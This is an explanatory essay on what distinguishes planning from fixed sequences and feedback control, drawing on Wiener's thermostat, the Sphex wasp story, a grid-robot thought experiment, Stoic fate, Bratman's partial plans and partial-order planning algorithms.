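# Planning, predetermined order and the criteria for intention

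## Fixed sequences, goal-seeking and plans

Planning is settling on steps in advance because one expects them to bring something about. Philosophers study it as part of the theory of action, psychologists and zoologists look for it in animals, and computer scientists have begun to look for it inside neural networks. All of them face the difficulty that much behaviour is orderly and reliably produces a useful result without a plan. A music box plays its tune to the end, a thermostat keeps a room at twenty degrees, a digger wasp stocks a nest with food for her larvae, and a traveller gets to a wedding in Lisbon. Only the traveller clearly has a plan. To explain why, it helps to ask what determines the next step in each case, and what happens when somebody moves or blocks something along the way.

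### The music box, the thermostat and the traveller

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book on cybernetics, the science of control and communication, Wiener (1950) used the music box as an example of a machine without contact with its surroundings. The figures on top dance in a pattern set by the mechanism, and their past movements have almost no influence on their next ones. Signals pass only from the mechanism to the figures. If someone holds a figure back, the mechanism will drag it along or jam, but nothing in the box detects the missed step. The box would also play the same tune in an empty room. It follows a *predetermined order*, a sequence of steps that is settled beforehand and would run the same way whether or not it served its purpose.

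An *end*, or goal, is the state of affairs that behaviour is directed at, not just the point where a process stops. In *The Idea of Teleology*, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992) criticised definitions so loose that a river would count as goal-directed because it flows into the ocean. On his account, rivers and falling stones have end points but no goals. The music box serves an end, but that end belongs to the people who built it or wound it up.

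A thermostat's next step depends on the temperature of the room. It turns the heating on when the reading falls below the setting and off when it rises above, so the boiler runs for longer if someone opens a window. Wiener calls this feedback, which means controlling a machine by what it has actually done rather than by what it was supposed to do. In one of his examples, the door on each floor of a lift shaft can open only when the lift is there. If it opened when the lift was due, a passenger would sooner or later step into an empty shaft. In another, grease stiffens in the cold and makes a heavy gun lag behind its controls. A feedback element measures the lag and adds an extra push, but too hard a push sends the gun past its mark and into wider and wider swings. Wiener also found feedback in driving. Because drivers steer left when the car swerves right, they can handle a light car or a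 heavy truck without a separate habit for each.

*Goal-seeking* is behaviour that corrects itself in this way towards an end, whether or not the system represents that end. To represent an end, a system needs an inner state that stands for the end and can go unfulfilled. A thermostat is goal-seeking in this sense, though philosophers dispute whether it has a goal in any fuller sense. The correction can be very narrow. If someone shuts the radiator valve, the thermostat keeps the boiler running and the room stays cold.

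Suppose the traveller's brother is getting married in Lisbon in June. In March she buys a plane ticket and asks for two days' leave, but she puts off choosing a hotel, since a plan can be partial. None of this brings her any nearer to Lisbon in March. A thermostat responds to a gap that exists now, whereas she acts on how one step will make another possible, and the ticket is useless unless she later gets on the plane. If the airline cancels the flight, she finds another or goes by train. If her brother moves the wedding to Porto, many of the steps change. If he calls it off, she stays at home, although nothing has gone wrong with the steps. A *plan*, then, is a structure of steps chosen because they are expected to bring about an end, and open to change for the sake of that end. The philosopher Michael Bratman writes in *Two Faces of Intention* that "we are planning creatures", by which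 he means that people frequently settle in advance on what they will do.

### The digger wasp

The wasp is the hard case of the four, though for decades many philosophers and cognitive scientists thought it was easy. The version they knew comes from a 1963 book by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting, brings it to her burrow, leaves it on the threshold, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the threshold and goes in to inspect again. Wooldridge reported that this once happened forty times, always with the same result. He compared the behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer's memory. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mechanical near-intelligence, and Daniel Dennett used the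 story repeatedly over thirty years, partly to ask whether human beings might be sphexish too.

Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its origin and found that it overstates what observers recorded. The French naturalist Henri Fabre devised the test and published it in 1879. He repeated it forty times on one wasp, and the others he tried in her colony were just as stubborn. But in a second colony, after two or three rounds, the wasps took the cricket by the antennae and dragged it straight in. In a third place, the wasps were fooled every time. Fabre claimed, without giving a reason, that most of the wasps were stubborn, and Keijzer remarks that this suited Fabre's general view of instinct.

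The story then reached the textbooks without the contrary evidence. Wooldridge's likely source, *The Science of Life* (1931) by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, reports the forty repeats and, in the same paragraph, a different result from the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. Their wasp, tested on several days, gave up the extra visit after four to seven rounds. Wooldridge omitted both the Peckhams' result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check for readers who knew little about insects.

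Later fieldwork also gave mixed results. Gerard Baerends (1941) got up to twenty repeats from a related wasp that hunts caterpillars. Walter Teschner (1959) confirmed that figure but got only three or four from another species of the same genus. The most systematic trial Keijzer found was Jane Brockmann's (1985). She tested 31 wasps, placing the prey in random order at fifteen spots between two and eight centimetres from the nest. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten stopped repeating it and took the prey in, five gave up searching for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested fourteen wasps, four kept repeating the visit and five stopped and took the prey in.

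Twelve out of 31 is a real tendency to repeat, but Keijzer undermines the inference from repetition to blind routine, though he does not claim that the wasp is clever. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round, so they must learn a new way of turning before they can skip it. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was almost certainly adaptive, because prey easily jams in the tunnel if the wasp pulls it in backwards. Inferring flexibility from a change in behaviour is no safer, because a wasp that drops the visit after four rounds may have found a better way to stock her nest, or the response may just have worn off.

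Even in Wooldridge's account, the wasp responds to changes around her, unlike a music box, because she notices that the cricket has gone and brings it back. Baerends described the behaviour as a chain in which each link is normally the precondition for the next. On that description, moving the prey returns the wasp to an earlier link. She can make some corrections within each link, but the order of the links resists change. An animal's behaviour can therefore be goal-seeking at each step while the overall sequence is close to predetermined, and a single example is not enough to class wasps, or anything else, as simply one or the other.

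Other observations fit the idea of a rigid whole much less well. Baerends's wasps looked after several nests at once and began some days by visiting a nest without bringing prey. He changed the number of caterpillars in an artificial plaster nest and showed that what the wasp found on this visit affected how much food she brought later that day and even the next. Her behaviour depended on how far the larva's feeding had progressed, which is much closer to the goal than the position of a cricket is. Teschner watched a wasp on a steep slope lose her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt, the wasp gripped it by the middle, hauled it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned.

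### Closed and open programs

Mayr described this mixture in terms that he traced to his own 1964 paper. A program, in his sense, is coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. In a *closed program*, the genes contain the complete instructions. An *open program* can take in further information during the animal's life, through learning or other experience. A gosling, for instance, is born ready to follow a parent but learns from experience which particular object to follow. Mayr thought that most instinctive behaviour in insects seems to run on closed programs and most behaviour in higher animals on open ones. He listed solitary wasps, the group that includes *Sphex*, among the partial exceptions because a wasp has to learn where her nest is.

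The idea of a program also resolves an old puzzle about goals. A future state cannot cause what an animal does now, so some philosophers concluded that talk of goals conflicts with ordinary causation. Mayr answered that the goal of goal-directed behaviour is coded in the program, which is material and exists before the behaviour starts.

Wiener sought mainly to explain correction by feedback. Mayr agreed that feedback is common and useful, but he thought the essential feature of goal-seeking is the program that starts it. His criterion is harder for an observer to apply. He conceded that biologists knew too little about the molecular basis of these programs to say much about them, and that they infer a program's existence from the animal's behaviour. Correction is easier to test, because an experimenter can provoke it by moving a cricket or opening a window.

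An open program is still not a plan. Experience fills its gap, but the gosling does not pick a parent by considering what following that parent will achieve. The traveller who leaves her hotel undecided will later choose one that suits the rest of the trip, and if none does, she can change the dates.

### Intention and intentionality

Mayr avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" in his account of animals because they raise psychological problems that he did not need to solve. Those problems cannot be avoided with the traveller. To have an *intention* is to be settled on doing something or bringing something about. Intending is more than wanting, since the traveller could want to see Lisbon for years without settling on going. It also differs from predicting. In *Intention*, the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future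 by the justification, if any, that people give for them. Melamed (2020), in *Anscombe and the Unity of Intention*, discusses Anscombe's example "I am going to fail in this exam". Most students who say this are making a prediction, which they would justify with the evidence that they have not studied. A student who means to fail, perhaps to spite a parent, can use the same words to express an intention, and would justify them with a reason for failing.

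*Intentionality* is different from intention. Philosophers use the word to mean that a state is about something. The traveller's belief that the plane leaves at nine is about the plane and her hope for sunshine is about the weather, so both have intentionality, though neither is an intention. Her intention to fly has it too. Writers on action add to the confusion by also using "intentionality" to mean that an action is intentional, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) does. Showing that an animal or a machine has states that are about the world establishes intentionality in the first sense, but does not yet establish that it intends anything.

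Anscombe began her book by dividing the subject under three headings, and the traveller's case illustrates each. In March she says "I am going to Lisbon in June", which expresses an intention for the future. She types in her card number with the intention of buying a ticket. She types it intentionally, but unintentionally wakes the cat with the tapping. The three do not always occur together. *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998), in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a "pure" intention for the future may exist before anyone has acted on it. A person can also drum her fingers on the table intentionally but for no particular reason, with no further intention.

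Anscombe nevertheless denied that the word has three meanings, and took the temptation to say so as a sign that philosophers did not yet understand the concept. Philosophers have tried to unify the three uses in two ways. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that giving the intention with which someone acts only redescribes the action in terms of a desire and a belief that explain it, with no extra state of intending. By 1978 he had recognized that someone may intend to write a book review before opening the book, when there is not yet any action to redescribe. Most philosophers since have treated intention as a mental state and used it to explain the other two uses. Some followers of Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, hold instead that someone who intends to do something is already on the way to doing it, however feebly.

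The choice affects what would count as evidence. An investigator who takes intention to be a mental state can hope to find it inside the agent before anything happens, while one who takes it to be action under way would look at the pattern of a longer stretch of conduct. Anscombe's first head is strictly the *expression* of intention, and wasps and cats have no language in which to express one. Animals may still fall under her other two heads. Melamed describes a cat as lying in wait for a pigeon, and counts this as speaking of an action as intentional.

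This leaves three questions. The traveller's plan is partly an order of steps fixed beforehand, so what does planning add to fixed order? She and the thermostat both correct their course towards an end, so what must be added to such correction before it amounts to intention? And if neither forty repeats nor four could settle what goes on in a wasp, how could anyone detect a plan or an intention in an animal or a machine?

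## Whether a determined system can plan

A computer program with no random element always gives the same output for the same input. This suggests an objection to machine planning. If the program and its inputs already determine what the machine will do, the machine seems to have no more of a plan than the music box does.

The objection confuses being determined with being fixed whatever the circumstances. A system is *determined* if prior causes, including its own inner state, leave only one thing it can do next. Its behaviour is *fixed whatever the circumstances* if it would have done the same thing in different circumstances. What a determined system does is a function of its state and its inputs. A fixed order is the special case of a constant function, which gives the same result for every input. The thermostat is as determined as the music box, but what it does varies with the temperature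 of the room. A planner's steps have to depend on the end and on what would bring it about. A determined system's steps can depend on both unless they follow a fixed order.

### Two programs on a grid

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom left corner of a five-by-five grid, and its target is the top right corner. It can move one square at a time up, down, left or right, but cannot enter a blocked square. Program A stores a list of eight moves, four to the right and four up, and replays them. Program B reads the map and finds every square the robot can reach in one move, then in two, and so on until it gets to the target. It then traces the route back. When no squares are blocked, there are seventy shortest routes, and B's fixed rule for ties happens to pick the one stored in A, so an observer sees the same eight moves from both programs.

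If someone moves the target to the top left corner before the robot sets off, the robot still goes to the top right under program A, but goes four squares straight up under program B. Both programs are deterministic, so determinism cannot be what stops A from adapting.

In another trial the target stays at the top right. B reads the map, computes its route and does not read the map again. Before the robot moves, someone blocks the middle square of the right-hand edge. The robot goes four squares right and one up, then runs into the block, just as it would under A. But B had computed a route that would have succeeded on the map it read. B could change the steps to reach the target while it was computing them, but not afterwards. A person who memorises a route and walks it blindfold is in a similar position, and few people would say that she never had a plan. B lacks *monitoring*, which means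 checking how a plan is going while carrying it out. If B read the map again before each move, it would detect the block before the robot set off. Of the seventy shortest routes, 55 avoid that square, so B could switch to one of them and the robot would still arrive in eight moves.

Monitoring without planning is possible too. A program could check the grid before every move and step closer to the target. It would handle many changes, but a U-shaped wall would trap it, because the way out begins with a move away from the target.

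In principle, adding monitoring to planning need not make a system worse. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gives a short proof of this for software agents. It compares a planner that produces a whole plan in advance with an agent that acts one step at a time and observes the results. The agent can do at least as well as the planner by gathering the facts first, running the planner internally and carrying out its plan step by step, provided that a fixed set of queries reveals the whole problem and that the queries and steps fit within the allowed number. If a real agent does worse than a planner built on the same model, the fault lies in how the agent presents the task to the model, what it chooses to observe or when it commits to an action, not in the environment.

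### A table with every answer

A system that does no searching can also produce B's behaviour. With the start and target fixed, each of the other 23 squares is either open or blocked, which makes 2^23 possible maps, or about 8.4 million. A table with one entry for each map, giving B's route or recording that there is none, would match B every time. Covering every pair of start and target would take 600 times as many entries, about five billion, which an ordinary computer could store. On a ten by ten grid, a single start and target would need 2^98 entries, or roughly 3 × 10^29.

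Moving the target distinguishes A from B, but it doesn't distinguish the full table from B, because the table changes course exactly when B does. Response times may not distinguish them either. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, Drew McDermott (2013) points out that a table of conversations would have to include typing times, since a person takes longer over a hard division than an easy sum. A table of routes could likewise include B's delays.

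McDermott was answering Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which claimed that two systems could be alike in everything they do, and everything they would do in other circumstances, while only one was intelligent, because they process information differently. Block imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. It finds one that begins with what the other person has typed so far and types the next line. Block concluded that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays is its programmers'. He allowed that Martians with psychological mechanisms quite different from ours could still be intelligent. By the same reasoning, a planner need not search in B's particular way.

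McDermott replies that programmers need not think up the table's answers. If somebody had a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could convert it into a table, which would just be an optimised version of the program. People should then grant the table whatever mental states they were willing to grant the program.

The route table makes this easier to picture, because the obvious way to fill it is to run B on all 8.4 million maps and store the results. But that history supports a narrower conclusion about planning than McDermott's. The table does contain plans, because B picked each route for leading to the target. When the robot looks up a route, though, it carries out B's earlier plan without working out where the moves lead. A habit may save effort in a similar way if it runs on a *cached value*, a stored score for an action that doesn't specify which outcome follows.

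If a person studied the map and wrote the list, Program A is also carrying out that person's plan. The person can write a new list if the target moves, whereas A can only replay the old one. A person can likewise carry out someone else's plan. For example, a courier may follow sealed directions one at a time without knowing where they lead. She has plans of her own, but she didn't plan the route. A well-designed sequence may therefore show that someone planned it without showing that its performer did.

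Behaviour still provides some evidence about what is inside. On a six-by-six grid, B's search works unchanged, but the table has no entry to look up. A larger table could cover that grid, but the number of entries needed grows quickly with the variety of inputs. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a table with one response for every 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10^400 entries. No physical system could hold that many, so a machine that handles that much variety is not a plain table, though it might still rely on simple rules rather than planning.

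The same work proposes a score for detecting tables by their size. The score is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs divided by the number of bits in the system. If each route takes up 48 bits, enough for 24 moves, the table of 8.4 million routes scores less than one ten-millionth. But to calculate the score, an investigator has to know the system's size, which can't be learned just by watching it. The score is also higher for compact programs, whether or not they plan. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues against any appeal to inner processes and attributes his machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour. That reply is hard to apply to the grid, where the table and B are built to behave alike on every map.

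### The Idle Argument

The idea that a settled outcome makes planning pointless is much older than computers. Cicero discusses it in *On Fate*, which the Logic Museum reproduces in Latin and English. Philosophers called it the Idle Argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. According to the argument, if you are ill and fate has settled whether you will recover, the outcome will be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so there is no point in calling one. Cicero notes that the argument works just as well without fate, starting from the claim that "you will recover" has been either true or false from all eternity.

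The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he denied that every fated event will happen whatever people do. He accepted this for some events. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, he will die then whatever he does. Other events are fated together with the events they depend on. It makes no sense to say that Laius will father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with a woman, or that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Likewise, a patient may be fated both to call a doctor and to recover, in which case he recovers because he called.

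This reply also applies to program B. The map and the program already determine that the robot will reach the target, but it would not get there if someone deleted the search. The mistake in the Idle Argument is to infer "this will happen whatever anyone does" from "this will happen", when an outcome can be determined without being fixed in all circumstances.

Carneades, a critic of the Stoics, thought Chrysippus had not gone deep enough. He argued that if everything has antecedent causes, then all events form one web of necessity and nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, he concluded, so not everything happens by fate. This is a different complaint, because a person's effort could decide the outcome without being up to her.

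Cicero reports how Chrysippus tried to make room for what is up to us. A push starts a roller or a spinning top, but the roller then rolls and the top spins because of their own natures. In the same way, something a person sees may prompt her to assent to it, but the assent comes from her own mind. Cicero thought that Chrysippus ended up supporting necessity against his will. Whether or not Cicero was right, the comparison explains how one outside event can affect different systems differently, as when moving the target affects A and B differently. It cannot explain planning by itself, because a roller also follows its own nature but does not plan.

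### Finished plans and random swerves

The French philosopher Henri Bergson argued that the future is as fixed in a planned world as in a mechanical one. In *Creative Evolution* (1907), he illustrates mechanism with the mathematician Laplace, who imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could calculate the entire future. Bergson says that on this view "all is given" and time does nothing. *Finalism* instead explains the world by purposes. In the extreme form that Bergson found in Leibniz, things merely carry out a programme arranged beforehand. Bergson calls this "only inverted mechanism", because it replaces the push of the past with the pull of the future and still leaves nothing for time to create.

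The charge is fair against a plan finished down to the last move, such as Program A's list, because replaying the list adds nothing to it. But Bergson's account does little to show that determined systems cannot plan. On his account, people who act propose an end, make a plan and then work out the mechanism that will bring the end about. To do this they must know what they can rely on, so they look for regularities in nature and count on like causes having like effects. B depends on regularity too, since its route would be of little use if the command to go right sent the robot in a different direction each time. Bergson thought that the intellect rearranges what it already knows, and that a fully free act brings in something nobody could have foreseen. If he is right, planning falls short of free creation and does not require it.

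Chance does not supply what a determined system lacks. Bergson described caprice as swinging mechanically between ready-made alternatives until settling on one. Epicurus feared that people would have no freedom if atoms followed fixed paths, so he proposed that atoms sometimes swerve very slightly without a cause. Cicero mocked this idea by asking whether the atoms drew lots to decide which would swerve. Carneades thought the Epicureans should have defended voluntary movements of the mind directly, since these have a cause in the mind's own nature and need no swerve.

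The grid example shows why the swerve is a poor source of planning. Suppose a program tosses a coin for each of eight moves and goes right on heads and up on tails. It reaches the top right corner about 27 per cent of the time, so it is less predictable than A and much less successful. If someone moves the target, the program still chooses its moves in the same way. B could use a coin to choose among the seventy shortest routes, and then nobody could predict which one it would take, but it would still find those routes by searching.

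### Free will and aims from outside

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, goes further and argues that an AI system could have free will, though he does not try to settle whether any existing system does. To have it, a system must act towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, it must have alternatives to choose from, and those states must make the difference to what it does. When someone raises an arm to vote, for instance, the intention to vote makes the difference because the arm would have stayed down without it and would still have gone up with it in similar circumstances. List argues that investigators should accept that a system meets these three conditions if they have good explanatory reasons for describing it that way. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of a real capacity, much as the success of physics is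 evidence for gravity.

Determinism seems to threaten the second condition. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. The exact state of a computer's circuits may allow only one next step. A coarser description, which mentions only the system's goals and beliefs, is compatible with many different circuit states, and these may lead to different actions. At that level the system has more than one option. This argument is sound, but it doesn't distinguish a system that plans from a roulette wheel, which also has more than one possible outcome when described coarsely but doesn't choose between them. Whether a system can plan therefore depends mostly on the other two conditions.

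List does not want his account to give free will to a thermostat or a simple chess computer. He points out that we can describe the chess computer as a rule that takes each position to the next, without mentioning choice. He would ascribe choice only where doing so explains clearly more. By this standard B probably has no free will either, since it also follows a rule that takes maps to routes. But B still works out steps towards an end, so planning seems to require less than free will as List defines it.

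His standard is hard to apply, though. In a footnote, List concedes a possible objection that the description may not have eliminated choice if the rule for the chess computer has to mention what the computer is maximising. The same difficulty arises with B. A full description of B's behaviour that doesn't mention the target might run to millions of entries, whereas "it takes a shortest open route to the target" fits on one line, so an explanation in terms of an end can be better even for a very simple program.

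Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, takes the opposite view and denies that present AI systems are agents. Agency, he says, involves an intention of one's own, an inner representation of the situation, a possible alternative outcome, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. He attributes variation in a chatbot's answers to random parameters that its developers deliberately built in.

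Rehak is right that the randomness adds no agency, but B shows that a system can plan without it. A system can also plan for an aim set from outside, just as a travel agent plans trips to places that her clients have chosen and that she may have no wish to see. Rehak writes that in "autonomous" systems people determine the goals and rules, and the system then pursues its tasks dynamically. That leaves the system some freedom over the means, and the means are what B plans. Rehak also flatly denies that these systems contain any representation of their situation. This is an empirical claim, and List cites evidence against it from Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who reported that language models learn representations of space and time.

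Rehak's argument about responsibility is stronger. He worries that calling AI systems agents draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build and use them. But people can hold those organisations to account and still accept that a machine plans. List himself holds that moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thinking as well as free will, and B can find its way across the grid without that capacity.

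## Why parts of a plan can stay open

Program B works out all eight moves before the robot leaves its first square. People rarely plan so thoroughly. The traveller had a plan when she bought her ticket to Lisbon in March, even though she did not know where she would sleep. In Bratman's (1987) theory, intentions are elements of larger plans, which are typically *partial*, meaning that they settle some matters and leave others for later. The plans are also hierarchical, in that each decision is a means of carrying out the one before. The traveller decides to go to Lisbon, then to fly there, then to take a particular flight.

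### What an unfinished plan does

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes two ways a plan can be partial. A *temporally* partial plan covers some periods and not others. For example, a woman may plan a morning lecture, an afternoon meeting and a trip to collect her child from school, but nothing for the time between the meeting and the school trip. A *structurally* partial plan includes an end but not all the means to it. The same woman may plan to pick up a book on the way back from the lecture before she has chosen a route to the shop or a credit card to use.

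One reason to leave parts of a plan open is that thinking takes time. While someone works out the details, the world may change and undermine her starting assumptions. People also have limited foresight, so a detailed plan for the distant future is often of little use. If the traveller had worked out in March which tram to catch in June, a change to the timetable could have wasted the effort.

Despite these reasons for waiting, the traveller has reason to make some decisions early, because other people need to know them. Her brother has to count the guests and her employer has to find cover for two days. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, adds that intentions help people coordinate with their own later selves. Someone who intends to buy bread today can plan on a sandwich tomorrow. But nobody needs to know in March which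 hotel the traveller will use. Coordination is therefore a reason to decide early only about the things that other people, or her own later plans, depend on.

An unfinished plan is useful because it gives the planner a definite problem to think about. Bratman and colleagues give the example of someone who decides to read a certain book today. She now has to work out how to get it, and can compare the library with the bookshop instead of considering everything she might do with her day. The requirement they call *means-end coherence* is that, as time passes, she must fill in the plan with whatever she believes she needs to carry it out. She can leave a gap as long as she fills it before the plan would fail.

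The plan also rules out options that conflict with it. A person's plans should all be able to succeed together if her beliefs are true, so she can dismiss any option that would prevent this without weighing its merits. Leaving details open makes such conflicts rarer. A plan to spend all her cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to pay cash for the book, but not with a plan just to buy the book, since she could use a card.

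This filtering saves effort only if checking for conflicts takes less effort than weighing the options, and if she does not keep reconsidering the plan. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could use a rough check, such as whether two activities overlap in time. They accept that it may let through some options that conflict with the plan and block others that do not. They were describing a design, and how much effort it would save is an empirical question.

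Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with someone who never fills in her plan. Brian Hedden argues that a theory of rationality needs only rules about how a person's attitudes fit together at a single time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) replies that it also needs at least one rule about reasoning over time, which tells people to fill in their partial plans. The traveller's case makes this plausible. She isn't at fault for having no hotel in April or in May, but if she never gets round to finding one, she has reasoned badly. A defender of Hedden could answer that at some moment she must have failed to intend a step she believed she had to take by then. That answer works for steps with a known deadline, but it's less convincing when a delay of any single day would have been harmless.

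### Five errands in forty orders

Suppose the traveller has five errands on the day before her flight. She has to get cash from the bank, buy a cake for her brother at the bakery, buy travel-sickness tablets at a pharmacy, post a parcel and leave her bicycle at a repair shop. The bakery and the pharmacy take only cash, and she has none.

She could do five errands in 120 different orders, and in 40 of them the bank comes before both the bakery and the pharmacy. If she wrote down one of those 40 and then found a long queue at the bakery, she would have to rewrite the list. The instruction "bank before bakery and pharmacy" allows all 40, so she can go to the post office while the queue shortens.

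Computer scientists call this *partial-order planning*. *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (Sacerdoti, 1975) argues that although people usually carry out plans one step at a time, a plan need not be a single sequence. Sacerdoti represented a plan as a network of actions with only some of their order fixed, and used this representation in a program called NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies). The lecture slides *Plan-Space Planning* (Nau, 2004) describe the general policy, *least commitment*, as not committing to an order or to particular objects until necessary.

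In planners of this kind, an unfinished plan has five parts:

- *Steps* are the actions chosen so far, such as buying the cake.
- *Ordering constraints* say which steps must come before which others.
- *Variable bindings* say which object fills each open place in a step. "Some open pharmacy" is an unbound variable, because the plan requires an open pharmacy but does not yet say which.
- *Causal links* record what one step does for another. A link from the bank to the bakery, for instance, records that the bank supplies the cash that the bakery requires.
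- *Unmet preconditions* are things that some step requires and that nothing in the plan yet supplies.

*Basic POCL Planning Algorithm* defines a partial plan by the first four parts. POCL stands for partial-order causal-link. The planner uses the unmet preconditions as a list of what it still has to do.

To plan the errands, the program begins with two dummy steps. "Start" supplies whatever is true in the morning, including that the traveller has her bank card, her parcel and her bicycle. "End" requires what she wants to be true by the evening: she has the cake, she has the tablets, the parcel is in the post and the bicycle is at the repair shop. These four conditions go on the to-do list. Cash is not among them, because she wants it only as a means.

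In each cycle, the planner takes one condition off the list and looks for a step that would supply it. Suppose it starts with the cake. It adds a visit to the bakery, puts that visit before End and records a causal link between them. The visit requires cash, so cash goes on the list. In the next cycle, the planner takes cash, adds a visit to the bank and links it to the bakery visit. It puts the bank first because the bakery visit requires cash, so nobody has to specify that order in advance. The bank visit requires a card, which Start supplies. When the planner comes to the tablets, it adds a visit to some open pharmacy. The same bank visit can supply the cash for this too, as long as the traveller withdraws enough for both.

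After each change, the planner also checks whether any step could undo a causal link. The parcel is too heavy to carry, so posting it requires the bicycle, and a link runs from Start, which supplies the bicycle, to the post office. Leaving the bicycle at the repair shop before posting the parcel would break that link, so planners call that step a *threat*. *Resolving Threats to Unsafe Links* gives three standard fixes: demotion, promotion and separation. Demotion moves the threatening step before the step that supplies the condition, which is impossible here because nothing comes before Start. Promotion moves it after the step that needs the condition, so the traveller goes to the repair shop after the post office. Separation makes the two steps involve different objects. If the traveller owned two bicycles and either could go for repair, the planner could require her to leave the one she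 wasn't using for the parcel. If none of these fixes works, the planner goes back and tries a different step.

Promotion cuts the number of possible orders from 40 to 20. The planner continues until the to-do list is empty and no threats remain. Every order consistent with the constraints will then work, provided the planner's description of the town is right.

Partial-order planning can avoid a lot of useless search. Nau points out that a planner that builds complete sequences may try many orders of the same actions before it finds that there is no solution. For example, if the errands include posting a parcel and the postal workers are on strike, every order fails for the same reason. A partial-order planner can find this problem once, when it searches for a way to post the parcel.

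McAllester and Rosenblatt's *Systematic Nonlinear Planning* turns the method into a simple algorithm that is sound (any plan it returns will work), complete (it will find a plan if there is one) and systematic (it never examines the same partial plan twice). The algorithm builds on Austin Tate's earlier planner NONLIN, which did not have to establish that a step's precondition would hold in every possible order of an unfinished plan's steps.

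Many planners of this type nevertheless choose a value for every variable before they finish, so "some open pharmacy" becomes a named shop before the traveller leaves home. In a footnote, Bratman and colleagues say that planners like NOAH used partial plans only as a stage in making complete ones, whereas their own proposal is to act on a plan while it is still partial.

The contrast with NOAH may be less sharp than the footnote suggests. Tate (1976) describes a system built around NOAH that was meant to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. The apprentice could say whether he could do a task. If he couldn't, the system could break it into smaller tasks and ask again, so the plan could stay coarse wherever he already knew what to do. Adding detail could also change the order of other parts of the plan.

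### Preparing for every possibility

The traveller could instead try to settle everything by preparing for whatever she might find. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions she can't yet answer, such as whether the nearest pharmacy is open and whether the cash machine works. A plan with a separate branch for each possible combination of answers would need 2^10, or 1,024, branches, and she would use only one of them.

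She may not need that many if the unknowns don't affect each other. "If the nearest pharmacy is shut, go to the one by the station" is good advice whether or not the library is open, and ten rules of that kind could cover all 1,024 combinations. She needs more branches when the right response to one unknown depends on the others. For example, if the station pharmacy is worth the trip only when the trams are running and the cash machine there works, she has to consider those unknowns together.

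*Open-ended planning* (Ortiz, 2000) proposes ways for a machine to handle unknowns with less work. In its example, someone asks a robot to fetch a pen from a cabinet in the printer room, which is across from the conference room. The robot has a map but does not know which office is the printer room. It would do better to head for the conference room and look around or ask than to make a plan for every office. In other cases it can assume what is usually true and check later, as drivers do when they set off for the shops assuming there is petrol in the car. It can also ignore an unknown that makes no difference, such as where a colleague called Mary is.

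Starting early is also risky. If the cabinet is locked, the robot may have to go all the way back for a key, so it should think about keys before it leaves. An agent can therefore have to consider first a detail that it will act on last. More generally, Ortiz contrasts a cautious agent, which considers every contingency and may deliberate too long, with a bold one, which may assume too much and end up where it can no longer reach the goal. He had only begun to implement his proposal, so he illustrates the trade-off with examples but does not measure it.

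### Programs and directions

So far, a partial plan has been something an agent completes and then carries out. In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller and Eugene Galanter and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram defined a plan as a process that controls the order in which an organism performs a sequence of operations, and compared it to a computer program. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) trace the use of the word "execution" in AI research mainly to that book. They suspect that the word led researchers to think of following a plan as mechanical, with all the intelligence going into making the plan.

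Agre and Chapman have four objections to this picture. Constructing such plans can take an impractical amount of computation. The world changes in ways the planner did not foresee. A mechanical executor needs more detail than any planner could supply. And someone still has to work out what the words of the plan refer to. For example, an instruction to put block A on block B does not identify which objects on a real table are A and B, unless every block has a bar code.

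Agre and Chapman prefer to think of plans as communication. Their example is a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go to the end of the street, cross straight over Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. They left out the lack of a sign for Essex Street near the crossing and a fence that made a short detour necessary. Three people who did not know the area all reached the station, though the missing sign bothered them. They could see only one hill, and they knew not to count a driveway as the first right. Agre and Chapman conclude that a plan is one of several resources a person uses in deciding what to do. The example shows how much a useful plan can leave out, though three people on one walk cannot show that all plans work this way.

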